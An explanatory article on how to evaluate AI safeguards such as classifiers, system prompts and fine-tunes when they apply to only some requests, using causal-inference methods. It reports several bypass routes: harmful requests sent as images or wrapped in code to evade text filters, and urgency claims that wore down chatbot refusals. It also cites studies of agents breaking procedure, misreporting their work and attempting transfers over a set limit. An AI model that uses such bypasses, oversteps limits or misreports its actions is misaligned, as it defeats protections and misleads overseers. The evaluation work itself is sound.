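# Assigned and applied safeguards: what tests of AI safety measures estimate when the measure is only partly in force

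## What it means to assign a safeguard and to apply it

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to reduce the harm that an AI system does or helps people do. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for weapon designs and extra training that teaches a chatbot to decline them. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions by developers that keep users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Evaluators usually test a safeguard by sending similar requests to the system under two conditions, with the safeguard on and with it off, and counting the harmful replies in each.

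An *assigned* request is one in the condition that is supposed to have the safeguard. The safeguard *applies* to a request when it actually acts on that request, in either condition. Assignment and application can differ because some assigned requests may never pass through the safeguard, and another copy of it may be running in the comparison condition without the evaluator's knowledge.

This distinction comes from clinical trials and economics. A patient assigned to a new drug may not take it, and a patient in the other group may get it elsewhere. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) lists several early, independent analyses of this problem, including those by Zelen (1979), Bloom (1984), and Baker and Lindeman (1994), who were studying pain relief in childbirth. The economists Imbens and Angrist developed the general framework in 1994, and again with the statistician Rubin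 in 1996.

### Classifiers, system prompts and fine-tunes

A *classifier* is a separate model that scores a request or a reply for danger. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested a simple arrangement called a gate. If the classifier's verdict is "unsafe", a fixed refusal replaces the model's reply. Otherwise the request goes to the model unchanged.

A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's conversation. It can't block anything itself and works only by changing how the model behaves. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports results for a similar device, a prompt that primes the model to refuse. This prompt had the unwanted effect of making the model itself refuse more harmless requests. The model refused 39 out of 100 with the prompt, compared with 8 with no defence.

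A *safety fine-tune* is a further round of training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It adds no separate part that can be switched off, so an evaluator who wants a comparison condition needs a second model without that training.

Products often combine the three. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes all of them in the company's chatbot, Claude. Training rewards Claude for treating political viewpoints even-handedly, a system prompt adds neutrality instructions to every conversation on the consumer site Claude.ai, and automated classifiers check for signs that a user is breaking the election rules. The training affects the model wherever it is used, while that system prompt applies only on Claude.ai.

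### From the switch to the reply

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a notice giving voters the wrong polling day, and the developer relies on a gate classifier to stop such requests. Four things have to happen before the classifier affects the reply.

A safeguard can be applied only if the developer has switched it on, and even a safeguard that a company has announced may not be on. In 2024 Anthropic said that Claude would direct people with voting questions to TurboVote, a source of voter information. When reporters asked Claude six such questions for Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, it never referred them to TurboVote, and a spokesperson said that "a couple of bugs" had delayed the rollout. An evaluator who relied on the announcement would have counted the safeguard as applied before it was running.

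Next, the request has to reach the classifier, and the classifier has to fire, which means that its score for the request crosses the threshold for action. These steps fail for different reasons, since the classifier can misjudge a request only if it receives it.

Finally, the action has to change the reply. If the model would have refused the request anyway, the catch adds nothing, as Karne (2026) points out in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. How much a safeguard can reduce harmful replies therefore depends on the model behind it. With no safeguard, one model that Zhang and colleagues tested gave harmful replies to only 3% of plainly worded harmful requests and 6% of the same requests shown as pictures. Another model gave harmful replies to 60% of the pictures, and a classifier able to process images cut that to 2%. A reduction that large was impossible for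 the first model, however often the classifier fired.

The chain looks different for the other kinds of safeguard. A system prompt reaches a request when it is in the model's input, and it "fires" only in the loose sense that the model follows it. For a fine-tune, the closest equivalent to being applied is that the tuned model produced the reply, rather than an older or backup version. Evaluators therefore have to choose which step counts as application, and they should choose it before they see the results. For a gate, firing is a natural choice. A change in the reply is a poor choice, because it is part of the test's outcome and nobody can identify it without knowing what the model would have replied without the safeguard.

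### Where assignment and application part

Some assigned requests never reach the safeguard. Zhang and colleagues put two text-only classifiers in front of a model and sent 100 harmful requests as text. One classifier blocked all 100 and the other blocked 81. When they sent the same words as pictures, without disguising them, neither classifier blocked any. The software drops the image before it calls the classifier, so neither classifier received the words to judge. A request can also miss a safeguard because of the interface it is sent through. Two companies told Proof News that its earlier test had not shown their election safeguards because the reporters had used the interfaces for software developers instead of the public chatbots.

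Other requests reach the safeguard but *bypass* it. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues encoded harmful requests, in one version by wrapping them in computer code for the model to complete. A text classifier received every encoded request and blocked 28 to 30 out of 100. It blocked 98 when the researchers gave it the original, unencoded requests, which no classifier in a real deployment would have. This shows that the classifier could recognise the harm when the encoding didn't hide it.

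A safeguard may also act *only in part*. Anthropic tested how often its models used web search, a protection against out-of-date answers, when users asked about the 2026 US midterm elections. Search was available for all of the more than 600 prompts, but Claude Opus 4.7 used it 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95%. Partial action within a single case is harder to record. If a classifier interrupts one reply in a long conversation and misses the next, a yes-or-no record needs a rule for whether the safeguard applied. The rule could be that it applied if it acted on the reply that the evaluator grades.

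The remaining gap between assignment and application arises when the safeguard, or something equivalent, *leaks* into the comparison condition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of this in trials that give some people access to an AI system and withhold it from others, because members of the second group may use a model on their own. In a safeguard test, the leak may be an older copy of a filter that nobody removed, or a similar filter in a customer's app. Creating a comparison condition without safeguards can take deliberate work. To find out whether its models could run political influence campaigns unaided, Anthropic tested them both with safeguards in place and with them removed. The latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards and training in place, but two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half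 without the safeguards.

### Units, potential outcomes and estimands

The *unit* of a test is whatever the evaluator assigns and counts, such as a request, a conversation, a user or a training run. The choice of unit limits what the test can show. An evaluator who sends ten thousand requests to one fine-tuned model can measure that model's behavior precisely, but learns little about whether the same training would work a second time. To learn that, the evaluator has to train several models with the fine-tune and several without, which makes the training run the unit.

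The unit also has to be large enough to keep cases from affecting one another. *More Powerful Multiple Testing in Randomized Experiments with Non-Compliance* (2016) states that the standard notation assumes no interference between units. Suppose an evaluator assigns conversations, and a user who is refused in one conversation rewords the request in another. If the second conversation is in the comparison condition, the safeguard has affected that condition too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to match the unit of randomization to the pattern of interference, which here would mean assigning users rather than conversations.

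*Random assignment* means that chance alone, a coin flip or its digital equivalent, places each unit in a condition. The two groups are then alike on average in everything that precedes the flip, including features that no one has measured. Three letters record what happens next:

- Z is assignment: 1 for a unit in the safeguard condition, 0 for a unit in the comparison condition.
- D is application: 1 if the safeguard acted on the unit, 0 if it did not.
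- Y is the outcome, here 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other.

The evaluator controls Z, whether the safeguard is assigned. D, whether it is applied, depends on the wording of the request, the route it takes and the state of the software. These tests are hard to interpret mainly because D is not randomized, so the requests to which a safeguard is applied may differ from the rest in ways that also affect the harm.

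A causal claim compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians express this with *potential outcomes*, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin later extended beyond randomized experiments. Each request has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if the evaluator assigns it to the safeguard and Y(0) if the evaluator does not. The effect of assignment on that request is Y(1) − Y(0). If a harmful reply is coded as 1 and a refusal as 0, a request that would get a harmful reply without the safeguard and a refusal with it has Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0, so the effect is −1. Each request goes to only one condition, so nobody can observe both values, but randomization lets an evaluator estimate their averages over many requests.

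Application also has potential values. D(1) indicates whether the safeguard would act on the request if assigned, and D(0) indicates whether it would act in the comparison condition.

An *estimand* is the quantity a study aims to estimate, and its definition specifies which units to average over. The effect of assignment is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over all units. The complier effect is the average effect among only those units for which assignment determines whether the safeguard is applied. A claim such as "The filter cuts harmful replies by a third" could refer to either estimand.

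### Compliers, never-takers and always-takers

The pair D(0), D(1) sorts units into four possible groups, whose names come from trials in which patients did or did not take a treatment. The safeguard applies to *compliers* only in the assigned condition, to *never-takers* in neither condition, and to *always-takers* in both. It would apply to *defiers* only in the comparison condition, but most analyses assume there are none.

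Terms such as "never-taker" and "complier" describe whether a safeguard is applied to a request under each assignment, and imply nothing about anyone's willingness. A request sent as an image is a never-taker if the classifier can read only text. The label is specific to that test, since the same request may be a complier when the classifier can process images.

Which groups exist depends on the comparison condition. *Sensitivity analysis for principal ignorability violation* (2023) distinguishes one-sided noncompliance, in which units in the comparison condition have no access to the treatment, from two-sided noncompliance, in which they do. In a test without leakage, noncompliance is one-sided and there are no always-takers.

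The advantage of sorting units by both values of D, rather than by what happened, is that assignment cannot change a unit's group. Assignment can change whether a safeguard applies, but the group is defined by what would happen under both conditions. Any comparison of Y(1) with Y(0) within a group therefore concerns the same units. *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (2025) credits Frangakis and Rubin with proving in 2002 that such a comparison is always a well-defined causal effect.

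### An invented example

In a hypothetical test, a developer uses a classifier as a safeguard. When the classifier fires, it sends the request to a more cautious version of the model, which still sometimes gives a harmful reply. An evaluator randomly assigns half of 20,000 risky requests to a condition with the classifier on and the other half to a comparison condition with it off. The safeguard is applied to a request if the classifier fires.

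Some requests in both conditions are well enough disguised that the classifier would not fire on them. Others come through a customer's app that has its own copy of the classifier and the cautious model, which the evaluator's switch does not control. The evaluator records this:

| Condition | Did the classifier fire? | Requests | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned (Z = 1) | Yes (D = 1) | 6,000 | 250 |
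| Assigned (Z = 1) | No (D = 0) | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| Comparison (Z = 0) | Yes (D = 1) | 1,000 | 50 |
| Comparison (Z = 0) | No (D = 0) | 9,000 | 2,200 |

Collecting 10,000 risky requests from ordinary traffic would be hard. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests that broke the company's election rules appeared in about 0.002% of conversations, or one in 50,000. At that rate, it would take about 500 million conversations to find 10,000 of them, which is a good reason to test on a prepared set.

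Because the example is invented, its hidden make-up is available too. Each condition contains the same mixture, where a real random draw would give only approximately the same:

| Group | D(0) | D(1) | Requests per condition | Harmful replies if in comparison | Harmful replies if assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | 0 | 1 | 5,000 (50%) | 1,000 (20%) | 200 (4%) |
| Never-takers | 0 | 0 | 4,000 (40%) | 1,200 (30%) | 1,200 (30%) |
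| Always-takers | 1 | 1 | 1,000 (10%) | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |

The never-takers are the most dangerous group here, assuming that a disguise good enough to fool the classifier often fools the model too. The switch affects a reply only through the classifier, so the harm rate does not change between conditions for either the never-takers or the always-takers.

An evaluator would not have this second table. The 6,000 assigned requests on which the classifier fired include 5,000 compliers and 1,000 always-takers, with 200 and 50 harmful replies respectively, but the evaluator would see only the total of 250. The 9,000 comparison requests on which it did not fire are a mix of 5,000 compliers and 4,000 never-takers. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) describes the same two mixtures in trials without defiers. The two smaller cells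 each contain a single group, because an assigned request on which the classifier did not fire must be a never-taker, and a comparison request on which it fired must be an always-taker. From those cells the evaluator can work out that 40% of requests are never-takers and 10% are always-takers, which leaves 50% as compliers, but cannot tell which of the 6,000 requests are compliers and which are always-takers.

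Even the table of hidden facts does not show how often the never-takers would draw a harmful reply if the classifier fired on them, or how often the always-takers would if it did not. The test never produces either situation. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* concludes that an experiment therefore cannot identify the average effect of a treatment on either group without further assumptions.

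## How to tell whether a safeguard was applied

In the invented test, the evaluator could learn about compliers and never-takers only from the column that recorded whether the classifier fired. In a real test, someone has to produce that column, and how they do it depends on the kind of safeguard. Two sensible methods can give very different application rates for the same requests.

### Counting a classifier's blocks

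A gate classifier is the easiest case, because every block produces the same fixed refusal message. Zhang and colleagues searched their stored replies for that exact message and counted each match as a block. They avoided looser tests, such as matching only the opening words, because a model may phrase its own refusals similarly, and a loose test would count those as blocks by the classifier. A separate AI model then judged which of the remaining replies were the tested model's own refusals.

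The total number of refusals can't replace these two counts. One version of the picture experiment sent the requests to a model called InternVL3 behind one of two guards. The judge counted 100 refusals out of 100 with GuardReasoner-VL, which can process images, and 91 with WildGuard, which reads only text. GuardReasoner-VL had blocked 99 of the requests and WildGuard none, so the application rates were 99% and 0%, although the two systems looked about equally safe.

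The percentages in the paper's title refer to the guard's *share*: its blocks as a percentage of all refusals, whether by guard or model. The researchers measured it for WildGuard in front of two models, with 100 requests in each test:

| What the guard received | Blocks | Model's own refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in a picture | 0 | All of them | 0% |
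| The encoded request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the encoding | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

This guard cannot read pictures, and no deployed guard would have the plain request. Zhang and colleagues point out that an ordinary results table would list the same guard, models, requests and judge for all three settings. Even a careful evaluator can end up in the third setting, because the most widely used benchmark of jailbreaks hidden in images stores the plain request next to the text that the attacker sends, without labelling which is which.

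The guard's share of the refusals is different from its application rate. With the encoded requests, its application rate was under a third, but the guard accounted for over 40% of the refusals. If the model refused more requests on its own, the guard's share would fall even if the guard blocked exactly the same requests.

An evaluator who runs the guard knows the wording of its refusal message, but outsiders who test a finished product have to infer which refusals came from a guard. Zhang and colleagues cite Hackett and Garraghan (2026), who inferred this from status codes, response times and wording, with an F1 score of 0.98. F1 is a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

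### Blocks and prevented harm

To find out what installing the guard changes, the researchers also ran the encoded requests with no defence. These are the harmful replies per 100 requests:

| Model and encoding | No defence | Guard receives the encoded request | Guard receives the plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, computer code | 57 | 48 (−9) | 1 (−56) |
| InternVL3, formal logic | 39 | 25 (−14) | 1 (−38) |
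| Pixtral, computer code | 60 | 44 (−16) | 1 (−59) |
| Pixtral, formal logic | 51 | 31 (−20) | 1 (−50) |

In the middle column of results, which gives the realistic figures, harmful replies fell by 9 to 20 per 100, though the smallest reduction was not statistically significant. Giving the guard the plain request made its benefit look 2.5 to 6 times as large.

Harmful replies also fell by less than the number of blocked requests. In the first row, the guard blocked 28 requests but harmful replies fell by only 9, presumably because the model would have refused or bungled many of the blocked requests anyway. Blocking the same share of requests can also have different effects on different models. When the requests were in plain text, WildGuard blocked all 100 for both models, and harmful replies fell from 5 to 0 with InternVL3 and from 45 to 0 with Pixtral.

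How often the guard was applied was easier to measure precisely than harm. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with encoded requests, the guard again blocked 28 to 30 out of 100, while the reductions in harm changed by 2 to 8 points. Block counts come from matching a fixed text, whereas the harm figures depend on a model's replies and another model's assessment of them.

A guard can block many requests and still be inaccurate. WildGuard blocked 78 of 100 harmless requests designed to look suspicious, and 13 of 100 ordinary harmless ones.

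Exact matching works only for a safeguard that replaces the reply with a fixed message. ECSO, another defence in the study, has the model check its own answer. If the check finds harm, the model describes the attached image in words and writes a new answer from that description. If the check finds no harm, or the request has no image, the user gets the original answer. On one model, 69% of code-encoded text requests drew harmful replies with no defence, and 68% did with ECSO. A tester would naturally record whether ECSO replaced the original answer, and for those requests the record would always be "no".

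### Instructions and the conversations that follow

A developer can check the software's logs to see whether a system prompt was in the model's input. This check usually gives an application rate close to 100%, but it doesn't show whether the model followed the prompt.

*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) analyses this problem for political scientists who randomly assign people to talk with differently instructed chatbots. The researcher assigns a *policy*, the rules by which the chatbot produces each message from the conversation so far. The participant experiences the *realized conversation*, the full sequence of messages from both sides. Each message depends on the earlier ones, about half of which the participant wrote.

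Fresh and Shin give the example of a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. A 40-year-old therapist steers it back towards politeness, while a 22-year-old internet troll answers with an insult and the exchange escalates. Both participants had the same assignment, but their conversations differed because of traits that probably also affect the study's outcome, their attitudes to democratic institutions. Fresh and Shin conclude that random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to the policy. Estimating the effect of the conversation that actually took place requires further assumptions.

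If the evaluator counts a safeguard as applied (D = 1) whenever its prompt was in the input, D is nearly the same as Z, which records whether the safeguard was assigned. If D is 1 only when the chatbot followed its instructions, D depends partly on the user, and users who persist until the chatbot stops following them may also be more likely to want a harmful reply.

A small test before the 2026 US midterm elections illustrates the difference. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), all five chatbots in NPR's test declined when first asked, but saying that the user was "in a hurry" overcame most of the refusals. After two or three prompts, every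 chatbot except Gemini had given lists of candidates to journalists posing as liberal and conservative voters. None gave a list to the journalists' independent voter.

Suppose all five companies have a rule against recommending candidates. An evaluator who graded only the opening reply would record that the rule was applied in all five chatbots. One who graded whole conversations would record that it failed in four of the five chatbots for the two partisan voters, and in none for the independent. An evaluator who needs both figures can record whether the rule was applied in each reply.

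Longer conversations may make this worse. *The Compliance Gap* (Kwan Soo Shin, 2026) cites Shayegani and colleagues (2025) and Saebo and colleagues (2026) as showing that system-level constraints weaken as a conversation drifts. A single yes or no for the whole conversation does not show when they weakened.

### Checking what the model did

Shin's own experiments compare what AI agents say they did with logs of the tools they used. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files. A model counted as complying if it opened each file individually instead of processing them in a batch.

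The paper's main result is 0% compliance in all 60 sessions under the default wording, but Shin gives that wording only as "check these files". If that was the whole prompt, the models had no instruction about method to disobey. A single correction during the session brought full compliance in 30 out of 30 sessions, which fits this reading.

The rates under the explicit instruction "do NOT batch read" are more informative. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini complied every time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 93% of the time, Mistral Small 90% and Llama 3.3 70B 10%. GPT-4o never complied, but it opened files individually 48% of the time when the prompt mentioned a deadline, so the rates may reflect something besides obedience. There were only ten sessions per model and wording, and the models are well behind current ones, so the individual rates are of limited use today.

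Compliance also varied with the procedure. Averaged over the six models, it was 4% when they had to mask personal data before analysing a file, 20% when they had to read three sources separately before comparing them, and 97% when they had to record a reason for each decision. Shin attributes this to training that rewards detailed, helpful text regardless of the order of the steps. The application rate for one instruction is a poor guide to the rate for another, even in the same model.

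Shin also tested whether people could detect compliance without the logs. Nine raters read only the models' text from pairs of sessions. The majority of raters identified none of the 15 items in which the model had complied. AI judges given the same text averaged 40 to 53% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. Scoring from the tool logs was at least 95% accurate.

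Shin argues that no reader of the text could close this gap. He relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that no analysis of a message can recover information the message does not contain. He is right about whatever the text leaves out. But the AI judges did better than chance on text where the human raters failed, so the text did contain some information about what the models had done.

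Even with complete logs, an evaluator has to decide which events count. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two older open models a rule that no bank transfer could exceed $1,000, then asked for larger ones. Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rule when it could only write text, but with a working transfer tool it attempted or completed prohibited transfers in up to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed.

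For requests that involved arithmetic, Llama attempted prohibited transfers in 82% of runs where the software blocked them, and completed them in 41% of separate runs where the software let them through. The rule's application rate was 18% if "applied" means that the model didn't try to break it, or 59% if it means that no prohibited transfer went through. Because the software blocked nothing in the second set of runs, the gap between 82% and 41% isn't the share of attempts that blocking stopped.

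### The product that the request goes through

Web search leaves a clear record because the software has to call the search tool. For its midterm test, Anthropic wrote more than 200 questions on topics such as candidates, voting procedures and key races, each with three variations. The search rates of 92% and 95% mentioned earlier are application rates for those questions, so roughly 30 to 50 prompts per model got no search. An overall rate doesn't show whether these were spread evenly or concentrated in one topic, such as registration deadlines. A model can run a search and still give the wrong date.

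In October 2026, six months after Anthropic published those rates, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good released *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), which covers seven AI products. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. On voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

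Bot Mutiny reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because some of the research had used an API, an interface for software developers. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers in an internal test and found them comparable.

Both statements could be true. The answers would be comparable if the safeguards ran on both interfaces, or if they ran only on the website and made little difference to accuracy. The nonprofit's reply supports its main point, because it suggests that a voter on the website would have received answers about as poor. It doesn't establish whether any safeguard acted on a particular answer. To establish that, the researchers would have had to record the interface, the model's instructions, and whether the model searched for each answer. They would also have needed more than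 the answer's text, since Claude.ai shows a banner pointing to TurboVote when users ask about registration or polling places.

The one-in-three error rate and Anthropic's search rates come from different questions and dates, and possibly different interfaces, so comparing them doesn't show that search doesn't work.

Researchers and companies had the same argument in 2024 over the earlier Proof News test. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, ran that test (Fortune, 2024). A Proof News reporter later showed how much the interface could matter by asking Claude whether climate change is a hoax. Through the API, Claude replied that there were "reasonable arguments on multiple sides", while the public chatbot firmly rejected the idea. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, told the reporter that companies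 should at minimum disclose which guardrails they implement and which they leave to developers. Outside evaluators need that information to record whether a safeguard was applied.

Developers' own records can also fail to show that a safeguard was off. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges there. A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the classifier logs had no entries for this traffic, and searching them would not have revealed any missed cases.

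Anthropic then had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message sent on those platforms during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out harmful replies. This was a reasonable way to look for misuse, but it is only a rough substitute for the missing record, because the original classifiers might not have blocked the transcripts that Sonnet 5 flagged. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's disclosure, notes that Anthropic also retroactively worsened one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk because of the gap.

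### Safeguards that cover part of a training run

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Safety researchers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. In reinforcement learning, a *reward function* scores each attempt at a task, called an episode, and training reinforces whatever scored well. If the reward function can read the reasoning, training may teach the model to write reasoning that looks good, and the reasoning would then be less useful as evidence. One training safeguard is therefore to hide the reasoning from the reward function.

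Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how the safeguard of hiding a model's reasoning from the reward function failed during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of episodes, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to the investor site Webull, Anthropic later reported that reasoning was exposed in at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

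When the unit of analysis is the training run, this one is hard to classify as safeguarded or not, because the safeguard covered about 92% of it. An evaluator can't exclude the exposed episodes, because every episode helped shape the same weights. The percentage covered is also an unreliable guide to how much the exposure affected the model. An earlier error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, but these were concentrated near the end of training, and Redwood Research considers it plausible that they affected the model's behaviour.

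Commenters on the post also disagreed about whether the 8% had any effect. Anthropic said the exposure was confined to computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. One commenter argued that rewards in these areas depend on whether the model completed the task, so its reasoning would have been irrelevant. Another thought the reasoning quite likely did matter, since a reward model would naturally penalise a stated intention to cheat.

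*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* includes a test that changes the reasoning in an episode, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the reward changes. The post also suggests a simpler check, which is to inspect 100 random samples of what the reward function received. If 8% of episodes are faulty and the inspector recognises every fault, the chance of missing the problem is about 1 in 4,000. If 2.7% are faulty, the chance is about 6%. Anthropic intends its new controls to bring exposure below 0.1%. At 0.1%, 100 samples would miss the problem about 90% of the time, and the inspector would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one case.

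Counting episodes or examples can also mislead if the model learns the wrong behaviour from them. Webull reports that an error in the training data caused Mythos 5 to learn some undesirable behaviours that it was only supposed to learn to flag. Anthropic found and fixed the error during training. Until then, a count of safety examples would have indicated that the safeguard was in force, even though it was having the opposite of its intended effect.

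### What errors in the record do to an estimate

Errors in recording whether the classifier fired don't change the estimated effect of assignment. In the invented test, 14.5% of assigned requests and 22.5% of comparison requests drew harmful replies, so assignment reduced the rate of harmful replies by 8 percentage points.

An instrumental-variable estimate does use the record. It divides the effect of assignment by the difference between the two application rates to estimate the effect on compliers. With a correct record the difference is 50 points, and 8 divided by 0.5 gives a reduction of 16 points. That matches the hidden facts of the example, in which the compliers' harm rate falls from 20% to 4%. Three kinds of error would change the result:

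| Application record | Rate if assigned | Rate in comparison | Difference | Estimated reduction for compliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 10% | 50 points | 16 points |
| The log loses one firing in ten | 54% | 9% | 45 points | 17.8 points |
| The evaluator guesses from the replies | 67% | 27% | 40 points | 20 points |
| Nobody logs firings in the comparison condition | 60% | 0% | 60 points | 13.3 points |

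In the third row, the evaluator has no classifier log and treats cautious wording as a sign that the classifier fired. This wrongly counts a quarter of the harmless replies on which the classifier did not fire. The comparison condition has 6,800 such replies and the assigned condition only 2,800, so the mistake raises the comparison rate more and narrows the gap. In the last row, the evaluator overlooks the copy of the classifier in the customer's app, so the gap looks too wide and the estimate is too small.

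Guessing from the replies whether the classifier fired also biases comparisons between requests on which it fired and those on which it did not. Among assigned requests, the true harm rates are 4.2% where it fired and 30% where it did not. Guessing wrongly puts 700 harmless replies, and no harmful ones, in the "fired" group, which changes the rates to 3.7% and 36%. The classifier looks more effective because the evaluator used the outcome to decide where it had fired.

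## The effect of assignment and how partial coverage dilutes it

The simplest analysis of a safeguard test estimates the effect of assignment, which trial statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. It compares the two conditions, counting every unit in the condition the coin flip assigned it to, so it needs no record of whether the safeguard was applied. In the invented example, the effect is 14.5 − 22.5 = −8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −9.1 to −6.9.

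The developer can use this number to decide whether to switch on the safeguard as it now works. For every 10,000 requests like those in the test, switching it on would prevent about 800 harmful replies. The disguised requests that the classifier misses belong in the calculation, because users will send them after the launch too. The number doesn't measure how well the safeguard works on the requests it catches, or how many harmful replies it would prevent if engineers made it harder to fool.

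Randomization protects this comparison as long as the evaluator keeps every unit in its assigned group, but missing outcomes can still bias it. If a slow classifier makes impatient users abandon their conversations, and the evaluator grades only finished ones, the graded conversations in the two groups come from different kinds of users.

The effect of assignment also depends on the conditions of the test. Murray, Swanson and Hernán (2019) point out in *Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* that two trials of the same treatments in the same population can have different intention-to-treat effects, both correct, if patients follow their treatments to different degrees. Similarly, if a chatbot's users start sending more of their requests as pictures, the effect of assigning a text classifier will shrink even though the classifier hasn't changed.

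### Dilution and sample size

In the invented example, the 16-point reduction among compliers shrinks to 8 points over everyone, because only half of the requests are compliers. More generally, if assignment affects the outcome only through application and never makes application less likely:

effect of assignment = (application rate if assigned − application rate in comparison) × complier effect

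Here that gives (0.60 − 0.10) × −16 = −8. This shrinking is *dilution*, and it makes an effect much harder to detect. To detect an effect half as large as reliably, the random error has to halve too, and because that error falls only with the square root of the sample size, this takes four times as many units.

The next table keeps the complier effect at −16 points and the comparison condition's harm rate at 22.5%, and varies the share of compliers. The last column gives the sample needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level:

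| Compliers | Effect of assignment | Requests needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −8 points | About 370 |
| 25% | −4 points | About 1,600 |
| 12.5% | −2 points | About 6,600 |
| 5% | −0.8 points | About 42,000 |

A rarely applied safeguard can thus need a hundred times as many requests to test as one applied more often, even if both work equally well when applied. A small test of a rarely applied safeguard will usually find no significant effect, whether or not the safeguard works.

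### Dilution before and after randomization

A null result is a reason to check how many people the intervention reached. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that talk to Reddit users about their toxic comments. The researchers invited 7,393 users who had each had a comment removed by moderation and scored as toxic by a classifier. Of these, 893 agreed to take part, and the researchers randomly assigned 553 to a chatbot and 340 to a control group that no chatbot contacted. Over the four weeks after the comment's removal, the two groups did not differ significantly in toxicity, further removals or how much they posted.

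The paper counts 553 conversations, but some consisted only of the chatbot's opening question. The analysis of how conversation quality relates to later behaviour excludes people who didn't answer, leaving 457 participants, so about 83% of those assigned to a chatbot seem to have replied at least once. At that rate, the effect on people who would reply is only about 1.2 times the effect of assignment, so dilution within the trial can't have hidden a large benefit. Many conversations were short, though, with a median of three messages from each side.

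Imprecision is a bigger problem. In the first of the trial's two waves, the estimated effect of assignment to a chatbot on the share of users who had another comment removed was −2.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −13.2 to +8.4). In the second wave it was +0.2 points (−8.0 to +8.5). The trial can't rule out a drop of five points, which would be useful to moderators. It also ran in 2023 and 2024 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about what current models could do.

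Most of the dilution happened before randomization, when 88% of the invited users did not sign up. The trial estimates the effect of a chatbot on people who accept an invitation, but a community deciding whether to send invitations needs to know the effect per person invited. In the first wave, about 20% accepted. Even at the most favourable end of that wave's interval, removals would fall by only about 2.6 points per invited user, assuming that the invitation itself had no effect. Foote and colleagues couldn't test that assumption because both groups had received the invitation, which in the first wave told users that an algorithm had flagged their comment as toxic. Randomizing the invitations would have measured the combined effect of the invitation and the chatbot.

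Optional protections have the same structure. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026), the company automatically moves users to a teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Whether the built-in protections apply then depends mostly on how well the system guesses ages. Parents get alerts about dangerous chats only if their account is linked to their teenager's, so some families will never have them.

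Linking the accounts doesn't guarantee application either. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, released in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the findings. The count in its title implies an application rate below 0.5%, although a rate per prompt may understate application if one alert is meant to cover a whole conversation.

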